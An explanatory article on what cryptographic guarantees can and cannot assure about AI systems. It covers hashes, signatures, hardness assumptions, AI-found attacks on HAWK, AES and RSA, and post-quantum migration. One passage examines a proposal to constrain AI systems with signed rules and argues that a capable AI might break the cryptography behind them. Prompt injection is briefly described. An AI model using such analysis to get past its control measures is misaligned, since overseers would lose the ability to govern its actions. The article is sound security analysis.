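# Cryptography and trust in AI systems: what cryptographic guarantees can and cannot assure

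## What a cryptographic guarantee says

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting information against people who want to read it, alter it or substitute their own. For most of its history it meant secret writing. Armies and diplomats enciphered letters so that couriers could carry them through hostile country. Since the 1970s the field has also produced digital signatures, which let anyone check who issued a document, and methods for one party to convince another that it carried out a computation correctly. Banks, messaging services and software publishers depend on these tools because the tools let people use data that strangers have handled.

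One company may train an AI model, another may host it, customers may send it their documents, and an auditor may want to know whether the model in service is the one somebody tested. Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, which determine what the model computes. All of these people would like some assurance about that file, or about the model's inputs and outputs, without taking anybody's word for it. Cryptography can supply part of that assurance. Judging how much requires reading each guarantee exactly, because each covers a narrow statement that people easily mistake for a broader one.

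In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes two kinds of trust that are easily confused. Interpersonal trust is reliance on someone's character, and it grows out of morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave predictably, and it comes from laws and security technologies. You can ask a friend to carry a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the postal arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Schneier worries that people will treat a fluent, attentive AI system as a friend when it is a service that a corporation runs. Cryptography supports only social trust, because it limits what a stranger can do but has no bearing on whether the stranger means well.

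### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every cryptographic guarantee can be written in one form: under assumption A, an adversary with resources R fails to achieve X at interface I, except with probability e. The adversary is any attacker with those resources. Katz and Lindell's widely used textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, gives a shorter version: "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The longer version splits "power" into resources and interface, and adds the assumption and the probability that the adversary succeeds by luck.

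The break, X, is harder to specify than it looks. Cryptographers settled on defining encryption as secure if an attacker cannot compute any function of the message from its encrypted form, the ciphertext. Weaker definitions allow serious leaks. Katz and Lindell report that students often begin by requiring that nobody can find the secret key, but a scheme that ignored the key and sent the message unencrypted would meet that requirement. If the requirement is that nobody can recover the whole message, a scheme could still expose 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. Even if nobody can recover any single character, a scheme could still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000.

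Resources are mostly computing time. The interface is what the attacker may see and touch, and guarantees often fail because a real attacker can see or touch more than the definition allows. Engineers once put encryption schemes with valid security proofs onto smart cards, and attackers recovered the keys by monitoring the cards' power consumption. The interface in the definition did not include the power supply, although, as Katz and Lindell point out, nothing was wrong with the definition or the proof.

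The assumption is usually an unproved belief that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. The probability e is necessary because a guess always has some chance of succeeding.

A cryptographic guarantee differs from a security test in that it places no limit on the attacker's strategy. In *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, a lecture on guarantees in machine learning, Szyller (2026) objects that people who test a system by attacking it assume that no better attacker will come along. Much of the evidence about how AI models behave comes from such tests.

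One example is the guarantee for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme published by the US standards body NIST and meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as the hardness of Module Learning with Errors, a structured version of the problem of solving linear equations disturbed by small random errors. The adversary can use any feasible amount of computing, including quantum computing, and sees the public key and the signatures that the signer has issued. The adversary breaks the scheme by producing a valid signature on a new message.

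### The basic tools

Cryptographers build larger systems out of a few basic tools, and they define each tool by a game that an attacker must win.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash function | A file of any length | A short string of fixed length | Finds two different files with the same hash |
| Commitment | A secret and a random value | A string to publish now; the secret and random value come out later | Learns something about the secret early, or opens one commitment to two different secrets |
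| Symmetric encryption | A secret key and a message | A ciphertext that the same key turns back into the message | Chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, and tells which it was noticeably better than by guessing |
| Public-key encryption | The recipient's public key and a message | A ciphertext that only the matching private key opens | Wins the same game with the public key in hand |
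| Digital signature | The signer's private key and a message | A signature that anyone can check with the public key | Produces a valid signature on a message the signer never signed |

The encryption game, with its two messages and one guess, tests the requirement about "any function of the message". An attacker who could compute some function of the message from the ciphertext could win by choosing two messages for which that function gives different values. In the course notes *Cryptographic Definitions*, Wu measures the attacker's success as the gap between how often it answers "message 1" when that is right and how often it does so when that is wrong. In a stronger version of the game, the attacker may also request decryptions of any ciphertext except the one it must guess about. The two messages must have equal length, so a scheme can reveal the length of every message and still count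 as secure. Secrecy also does not prevent tampering with a ciphertext. Wu defines protection against tampering by a separate game, and reserves the name "authenticated encryption" for schemes that pass both.

Commitments need the random value because secrets are often guessable. If a developer published the bare hash of a test score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 candidates and see which one matched. Szyller suggests that developers use commitments to fix their training data and settings, then reveal them later. An outsider could then be sure that the developer had not changed them after committing, but not that the training run had used them.

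### The signature forgery game

Before 1988, authors often described signature schemes as secure without specifying against what. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, supplied the missing terms, and their strictest combination became the standard definition. Matthew Green's note *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* gives it as a game in three steps:

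1. An honest referee, the challenger, generates a private signing key and a public verifying key, and gives the public key to the adversary.
2. The adversary asks for signatures on messages of its own choosing, as many as its computing time allows, and receives them. Each request may depend on the earlier answers.
3. The adversary outputs one message and one signature. It wins if the signature passes verification and the message is not one it asked about in step 2.

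The scheme is secure if every feasible adversary wins with only negligible probability.

Steps 2 and 3 both favour the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues justify the generosity of step 2 by citing a notary, who has to sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. In step 3, a forgery on any new message counts, even if the message is gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues ranked breaks by how useful they are to the attacker, from recovering the private key down to this kind of forgery, and a scheme that prevents the least useful break prevents all the others.

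Plain RSA fails the game in two ways. The signer produces a signature s by raising a message m to a secret power modulo a large number N, and anyone can verify s by raising it to a public power e modulo N and checking that the result is m. An attacker can therefore pick s at random and compute m = s^e mod N, which gives a valid signature on m without any request to the signer, though m will be meaningless. RSA is also multiplicative, so the signature on a product of two messages is the product of their signatures. An attacker who wants a signature on a particular message can split it into two factors, request a signature on each, and multiply the results. Practical schemes prevent both attacks by hashing the message before signing.

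Green's note also describes a stricter game, in which the attacker wins even by producing a second valid signature on an already signed message. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, does not meet that standard, and this caused many problems in Bitcoin.

The game does not cover key theft, because the private key never leaves the challenger. A signature that the attacker gets by asking does not count as a forgery either, as Goldwasser and colleagues state, so someone who persuades a signer to sign a ruinous contract has not broken the signature scheme.

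### Negligible probability, bits and reductions

Every cryptographic scheme has a security parameter k, roughly the length of its keys, and an attacker's chance of success is a function of k. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* call such a function negligible if its product with any polynomial in k tends to zero as k grows. For example, 2^−k is negligible but 1/k^100 is not. Because the definition only describes a trend as keys get longer, it is little help in choosing a specific key length.

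Engineers measure security in bits. Under NIST's glossary definition of *security strength*, a scheme has S bits of security if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations, so each further bit doubles the work. *Computational-Statistical Bit-Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) also accounts for the attacker's probability of success. When the attacker is searching for a secret, n bits of security means that the work required for any attack, divided by its probability of success, is at least 2^n. An attacker who tries 2^40 of the 2^128 possible keys succeeds with probability 2^−88, so the ratio is 2^128, the same as for trying them all. The paper also shows that this ratio gives misleading results in games where the attacker only has to guess one bit, as in the encryption game.

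A reduction connects the assumption to the game. It is a procedure that would use any successful attacker as a subroutine to solve the problem assumed to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to turn any forger against their scheme into a method of factoring large numbers, so forgery is infeasible if factoring is.

A reduction can give a weaker guarantee than the assumption it starts from. Pointcheval gives the bound for a signature scheme that hashes a message and then inverts a one-way function (easy to compute, hard to undo) with the private key. The probability of forgery is at most the number of hashes the attacker computes, times the probability of inverting the function in slightly more time than the attacker takes. If that second probability is 2^−128 and the attacker computes 2^60 hashes, the proof shows only that the probability of forgery is at most 2^−68. The proof also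 treats the hash as a truly random function, which no real hash is.

A cryptographic guarantee can also apply to something other than the system people use. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) give the example of Bluetooth pairing in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. Two devices exchange points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate, to agree on a secret key, and their owner compares six-digit codes to rule out an intruder. In 2009 Lindell published a rigorous proof that this was secure, but nine years later Biham and Neumann broke the protocol. In their attack, an intruder replaced both y coordinates with zero, and with 25% probability the two devices agreed on the key zero. The codes still matched because the real protocol computed them from the x coordinates alone. Lindell had analyzed a version that computed them from both coordinates, in which the owner would almost certainly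 have seen two different codes. Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call such proofs "arguments", and the Bluetooth case is a fair reason for doing so.

### A fingerprint for 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up a 140-gigabyte file. The developer runs the file through SHA-256, a standard hash function, and publishes the 32-byte result. A hospital that downloads the weights from a third party's server hashes its own copy and compares the two results. If they match, the hospital has the developer's file, bit for bit.

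A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so there are 2^256 possible hashes. There are vastly more possible 140-gigabyte files, so some of them must share a hash. The guarantee is that nobody can find two files that do. Suppose an attacker hashes q different files. They form about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−256. At q = 2^128, the expected number of matches is one half, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. NIST's *Hash Functions* therefore lists SHA-256's strength against collisions as 128 bits, although its output has 256.

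The number 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 hashes a second, the search takes 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about eleven trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need eleven billion years. These figures assume that no attack is faster than blind search. Researchers found a faster attack on SHA-1, an older function, and NIST barred the function from digital signatures at the end of 2013.

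A collision is enough only for an attacker who prepares both files. A dishonest developer might make a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, give the harmless one to testers and deploy the other. An outsider who wants to pass off tampered weights has a harder job, because the hash they must match is already fixed. NIST puts the strength against this second attack at 256 bits minus a correction for file length, which leaves about 225 bits for a 140-gigabyte file.

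A matching hash makes it almost certain that the hospital has the published file, but the hospital still knows very little about the model. The hash does not identify who trained it, since anyone can hash any file. It does not show whether the training data was poisoned, private or unlicensed, or whether the model gives dangerous medical advice. If the hospital uses the model over a network instead, the published hash does not establish that the server is running that file. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Changing one bit of one weight produces an unrelated hash, as does a routine conversion to lower precision, and the hospital cannot distinguish either change from sabotage using the 32-byte hash alone.

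### Integrity, truth and trustworthiness

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can read the data, and encryption provides it. Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that nobody has altered the data, which the hospital checked with a hash. Authenticity means that the data came from the holder of a particular key, and a signature provides it. None of these properties guarantees that what the data says is true. If a developer signs a statement that its model never saw patient records, the signature proves that someone signed it with the developer's key, but the statement may be false. No property of the file in transit can establish that the model is trustworthy either, because that depends on how the model will behave for the people who rely on it.

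Schneier argues that integrity will be the main security problem for AI. An attacker would most like to control an AI adviser's output, would eavesdrop if that weren't possible, and would disrupt the adviser as a last resort. An adviser that a foreign power may have manipulated is useless, however accurate it is otherwise. Schneier says most current attacks on AI already target integrity. Examples include stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars and prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that a model treats as an instruction.

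The argument depends on a broad sense of "integrity". *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier, 2025) extends the term from protection against tampering to the correctness of data from collection to deletion, so that it also covers honest mistakes. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that Schneier's example at a conference in March 2026 was the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disabled Windows machines around the world without any attacker. A hash check on that update would have confirmed that each machine had received exactly what CrowdStrike sent. Likewise, a malicious email can reach an AI assistant encrypted, unaltered and correctly signed by its author, and still hijack the assistant.

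Because this definition of integrity is so broad, most attacks on AI count as integrity attacks. Giving integrity priority still seems right, because a model acts on whatever it receives, but hashes and signatures protect integrity only in the narrow sense. For the rest, Schneier looks partly to research on verifiable sensors and auditable outputs, and partly to law: transparency rules, minimum security standards, and penalties for the companies that build and control AI systems.

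## Hardness assumptions and how AI has tested them

A security proof depends on a hardness assumption. If the assumption is false, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees security. For decades only people tested such assumptions, but in 2026 AI models began to test them too. One model's attack eliminated a candidate for a US signature standard. Other models have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but the models' developers have not described those weaknesses publicly.

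### The problems underneath

RSA's security depends on factoring being hard. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product N. Anyone who recovers them can compute the signer's secret exponent.

Most other public-key cryptography in use depends on the discrete logarithm problem. In its simplest form, the attacker knows a prime p, a number g and the value of g^x mod p, and has to find x. Elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA apply the same idea to points on a curve. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer would solve both factoring and discrete logarithms quickly, so standards bodies looked for other problems to base cryptography on.

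The leading replacement is learning with errors (LWE). The secret is a list of n whole numbers. The attacker sees many equations in those numbers, each with random coefficients and a slightly wrong result, and all arithmetic wraps around at a modulus q. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and the modulus is 17. The coefficients (4, 7) give 12 + 35 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes it 14. School algebra would recover the secret from about n equations if they had no errors, but each step adds multiples of equations together, which makes the errors grow until they hide the answer.

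Cryptographers usually picture LWE geometrically. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space that may have hundreds of dimensions. The correct results of the equations form one grid point, the published results form a point near it, and the attacker has to find the grid point.

Plain LWE has large keys because its coefficients fill a large table of random numbers. Designers save space by giving the table a pattern, in which they choose one row of n random numbers and produce the other rows by shifting it along, changing the sign of each number that wraps around. With n = 256, one row determines a block of 65,536 entries. Module-LWE, the structured version behind ML-DSA, arranges such blocks in a small grid, whose size is called the rank, k. ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on a secret key, keeps n at 256 and uses k = 2, 3 or 4 for its three security levels. The pattern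 saves space and time, but an attacker may find a way to exploit it.

No one has proved any of these problems hard, because such a proof would also have to prove that P ≠ NP. Their answers are easy to check (for factoring, by multiplying the factors), so they belong to the class NP, and if P = NP, every problem in NP has an efficient solution. Proving P ≠ NP would still not be enough, because factoring may be easier than the hardest problems in NP, and because cryptography needs randomly chosen instances to be hard, not only the worst ones. LWE has an advantage on the second point, because a reduction shows that solving random instances is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems in the worst case, though no one has proved those problems hard either.

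The evidence for these assumptions is a history of failed attacks, which the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks is weaker evidence than it looks (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026). Public-key cryptography needs an operation that is easy to do but hard to undo without a secret shortcut, and people have found only a handful of mathematical objects that provide one. Green doubts that enough people have studied even factoring for us to be certain that no good attacks remain. Symmetric ciphers such as AES need no shortcut, so their designers can scramble the data in deliberately messy ways, and Green expects these ciphers to hold up better.

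### Is exhaustive search all that is left?

Some proposals for controlling AI assume that cryptography would withstand any level of intelligence. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose a module that checks an AI system's commands before they reach a car or a power plant, with signatures to stop the system from altering the rules. They argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key. They estimate that this would take about 6 × 10^47 years for a 256-bit key, even if eight billion people each contributed a 128-core processor that tested one key per core in every clock cycle.

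The arithmetic is right for exhaustive search, but faster attacks are already known for the problems that Wang and colleagues name (factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves). The fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes roughly exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps to factor a number N. That is why NIST rates 2048-bit RSA at only 112 bits of security. On a 256-bit elliptic curve, a general-purpose method takes about 2^128 steps, not 2^256. Designers compensate with longer keys, but they can do so only for the algorithms they know about.

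Wang and colleagues do make their claim conditional on the underlying assumptions remaining valid, and their whole argument depends on that condition. Against human attackers, it may be enough that nobody has found a fast algorithm, but an attacker of unlimited intelligence would find any that exists, so security against it requires that there be none. The claim comes closest to the truth for a symmetric cipher such as AES with a 256-bit key, where the best published attacks on the full cipher barely improve on trying every key, though even there it is a conjecture.

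### HAWK, AES-128 and RSA-1024

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures. Its designers included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK depends on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which the attacker sees two descriptions of the same lattice and must find the transformation that carries one into the other. The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

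Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs. Every lattice has some obvious symmetries, such as reflection through the origin. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a less obvious symmetry could attack HAWK, but they did not know whether finding one was feasible. The model found one. Several copies worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on how to organize the project.

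For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports a running time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same rate, 2^64 operations would take that server about 28,000 years. The attack is still impractical against the versions meant for real use because it takes exponential time. But it roughly halves their bits of security, and restoring them would mean doubling the key size of a scheme whose main attraction was efficiency.

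Birch (2026) recounts in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team had meanwhile used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach.

Birch calls the attack new mathematics. Green, an expert in the field, disagrees, saying that the techniques were well known and the model applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green's account is arguably more worrying, because many other schemes have never been searched thoroughly for weaknesses either. People have also broken candidates late in the process. SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate, fell to an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

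The AES result is much further from practice. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds build a large table of intermediate values and search it for matches. In one stage, the attacker had to guess among 256 possibilities and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever guess is right, so the attacker no longer needs to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the net gain is still a factor of 200 to 800.

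Even so, the attack takes 2^89 operations, and the victim must first encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years, so nobody can run the attack to check it. The model found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key.

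A more recent attack targets LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best previous attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Anthropic reports one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but its security margin is smaller than its designers had reason to expect.

In November Google DeepMind reported two results on RSA with 1024-bit keys, a length now used mainly in old systems. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures and found a more efficient way to factor keys. According to the journalist Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, one forgery takes four billion queries,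 and computing costs fell 3.5-fold. At a thousand queries a second, four billion would take 46 days. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both methods.

AI agents also helped set two factoring records in September, for numbers of 862 and 896 bits, but Birch points out that these involved no new mathematics. The agents rewrote an existing algorithm to run on a large group of graphics processors. The formula for the number field sieve implies that factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and that factoring a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. Better engineering can plausibly bring 1024-bit numbers within reach, but 2048-bit numbers would require a new idea or a quantum computer.

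### Refutations that apply only to enormous inputs

Disproving a hardness assumption may not make any real system less secure. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns satisfiability, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to meet a list of conditions, each involving only a few variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. According to the ETH, when each condition involves three variables, every algorithm still needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Computer scientists have used the ETH as a premise in many proofs that other problems are hard.

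On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the ETH, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. The next day Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does more than try every combination. The threshold is 2^(10^10) variables for the main version and 2^131071, a number with 39,457 digits, for a refined version. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so on any input that could fit in a computer, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

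The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is nevertheless false, and every lower bound that assumed it has lost its premise. The two facts are compatible because the ETH, like the definition of a negligible probability, describes a trend as sizes grow without limit, while a real key has a fixed size.

The same distinction applies to the four papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. The company had shared them two weeks earlier with several cryptographers, whose conclusions appear in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) report *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of Module-LWE. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices.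 Some of the other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

Apart from minor factors, the quantum algorithm takes n^(poly(k) log n) steps, where n is the size of each structured block, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. This equals 2^(poly(k) × (log n)²), with logarithms to base 2. If a designer seeks more security by raising n from 256 to 65,536 while holding k fixed, log n rises from 8 to 16 and the exponent grows by a factor of four. Under previously known attacks, the exponent grew roughly in proportion to n, so the same change would have raised it by a factor of about 256. A scheme scaled up this way therefore gains far less quantum security than its designers believed.

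ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead hold n at 256 and raise k. Log n then stays at 8, the running time becomes 2^(64 × poly(k)), and every increase in k still raises the exponent. The formula leaves out the polynomial and the constants, so it doesn't give an actual number of operations, but CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. Those versions are designed to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so the new attack is far slower than the old ones at the sizes people use.

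FN-DSA, a third scheme that NIST is standardizing, does reach its higher security level by raising n, from 512 to 1024. Ryan (2026) argues in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it is safe for now because the attack helps only when n is far larger. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, often uses an n of 32,768 or more with a rank of 1. These parameters are more favorable to the attack than FN-DSA's, and CIRG left open whether better versions of the attack could threaten practical systems outside the NIST standards.

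Until November, the best practical attacks ignored the pattern in structured lattices, and designers treated it as harmless to security. There is now proof that the pattern weakens security at some size. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon and advises users of the NIST standards to choose the highest security level that is practical for them. It also wants the move to post-quantum cryptography to continue, since a far smaller quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves. Ryan advises anyone already using the standards to do nothing yet, because a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys is the greater danger.

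### The discoveries nobody has described

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued a joint statement warning about a separate matter. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). They did not name any of the companies (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*).

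The official texts of that day differ in tone. In the joint statement, the three agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The accompanying guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not write that anyone had broken those methods, and it currently approves none of them for such networks. It accepts larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) also quotes officials describing the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting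 sensitive information". A threat can be significant without being immediate and widespread, but a reader who saw only one of these phrases would get the wrong idea.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws are mathematical and do not come from errors in anyone's software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies say the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", without the word "widespread" that the agencies used. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

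Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not name the schemes or say how much less computation an attack now needs. The remedy is to adopt post-quantum standards, which suggests that RSA, elliptic curves and related schemes are affected, but this is an inference. The published words would fit a practical break. They would also fit a thousandfold reduction in an attack that needed a trillion times too much computation, which would still be impractical. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after the agencies' announcement, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." *'This isn't over'* (Nolan, 2026) reports the remark and adds that Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures, fell by as much as 14% the next day.

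Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies and the agencies on the most important points: that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, that nobody can yet carry out an attack, and that no hostile government has found the same thing. There are good reasons for secrecy while so many systems remain exposed. But the companies could reduce the trust required later by publishing a cryptographic commitment to their full write-up, which their statement does not include. The commitment would reveal nothing now and would later prove what they knew and when.

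The dispute has since moved to whether such research should continue at all. By 7 December the government and the industry disagreed over possible restrictions. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls would harm national security. On 8 December the NSA would not say whether it had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

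### Failure backwards and failure forwards

The damage from a broken assumption depends on the tool that relies on it. With encryption, a break can expose data sent years earlier. Suppose a clinic sends patient records to an AI service in 2026, using an elliptic-curve exchange to agree on a key, and somebody records the traffic. If that person learns to break the exchange in 2033, they can read the records, and no software update can prevent it. Modern protocols use a fresh key for every session, which protects old traffic if someone later steals a long-term key, but not if someone breaks the mathematics of the exchange itself. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

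If a signature scheme is broken in 2033, a hospital that checked a developer's signature in 2026 was still right to rely on it then. After the break, however, anyone can sign anything in the developer's name, including a document dated 2026. An old signature then proves nothing unless independent evidence shows that it existed before the break. A timestamp can supply that evidence if a service or public log records the hash of the signed document on the day it is signed. The record itself must be protected by cryptography or another safeguard that remains secure after the break.

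| Tool that fails | Items made before the break | Items made after it |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Anyone who kept the ciphertext can read it | No secrecy |
| Digital signature | Good evidence only with a timestamp | Anyone can forge |
| Hash function, once collisions are easy | The hash of an honestly made file still protects that file | A dishonest author can prepare two files with one hash |
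| Commitment whose secrecy depends on the assumption | Outsiders can read the secret early | No secrecy |
| Commitment whose binding depends on the assumption | The author of an unopened commitment can change the answer | The author can cheat at will |

Encryption is therefore more urgent to replace than signatures, and it is being replaced first. Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do Signal and iMessage, while ML-DSA is only starting to appear. A June 2026 executive order set deadlines for the US government, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) instructed agencies on how to carry it out. Matishak and Martin report that the most important federal systems must change their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, with everything else due by 2035. Otto instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.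 New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027.

### Does attacking cryptography make it stronger?

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the three cryptographers who defined signature forgery in 1988, takes the traditional view that confidence in cryptography should come from its surviving determined attacks. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that surviving better attackers therefore justifies more confidence, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption and so has a commercial interest in the public's faith in cryptography, but the argument is old and does not depend on that interest.

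Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, is less confident that anything will survive the testing, and argues that public-key encryption rests on shaky assumptions that AI might break. Pimpale starts from the famous problems that AI models solved in 2026 after decades of human effort had failed. This matters for encryption because decades of failed human effort are also the main evidence that factoring is hard. In an interview with Nolan the day before the agencies' warning, Prince similarly predicted that AI would make some supposedly hard problems much easier. He suggested that historians may call what is now under way a preparation for "post-AI cryptography".

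The attack on HAWK supports Goldwasser's argument. It came before anyone depended on the scheme, the designers could check it, and it eliminated a weak candidate before NIST could adopt it. The December discoveries fit the argument less well. They concern cryptography already in use, and someone may have recorded encrypted traffic to decrypt later. The public also does not know what the attacks target, so it cannot gain confidence from them. Green considers the timing somewhat lucky because the world was already replacing its public-key cryptography when the new attackers arrived.

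How bad things could get depends on whether the secret shortcuts that public-key encryption needs exist. Theorists use the name Minicrypt for a world where one-way functions exist but these shortcuts do not. People there could still sign documents and encrypt with keys they had shared in advance. But two strangers could not agree on a secret over an open line, as a browser and a website do each time someone opens a secure web page. Nothing published in 2026 shows that we live in Minicrypt, and no proof rules it out.

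### Ways to depend on less

A hybrid scheme combines two methods so that an attacker must break both. To agree on a key, two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM side by side and hash the two resulting secrets together. Someone who learns only one of the secrets still cannot compute the hash. To authenticate a message, the recipient requires two valid signatures, one from each method. CIRG recommends hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations, because one discovery might otherwise defeat both. If the undisclosed weaknesses are in elliptic curves, the common pairing of a curve with a lattice will depend more on the lattice than its users intended. CIRG also urges NIST to standardize more schemes with different designs, even if they are slower.

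Engineers can also make algorithms replaceable, so that they can swap out a broken one without rebuilding the system around it. This requires an inventory of where each algorithm is used and devices that can accept a new one. A chip with a fixed verification key in permanent memory cannot accept a new algorithm. If two computers negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker may be able to make them use the weakest. Replacing an algorithm also does not protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

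A more conservative option for signatures is to build them from a hash function alone. In the simplest design, the signer generates 256 pairs of random values and publishes the hash of each value. To sign a message, the signer computes its 256-bit hash and, for each bit, reveals the first value of the corresponding pair if the bit is 0 or the second if it is 1. A forger who wants to sign a message with a different hash needs at least one unrevealed value, and would have to invert the hash function to get it. The signer can use each set of pairs only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the values. Practical schemes therefore combine many one-time keys under a single public key.

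Two of these schemes, LMS and XMSS, are on the NSA's list for signing software and firmware (Stern, 2026). Both require the signer to keep a reliable record of which one-time keys it has used. Stateless versions don't need this record, but their signatures are roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 2.4 kilobytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, a difference that hardly matters for a 140-gigabyte file. Progress on factoring or lattices would not weaken a signature that depends only on a hash, and Wang and colleagues' signed rules for AI systems would be a natural place to use one.

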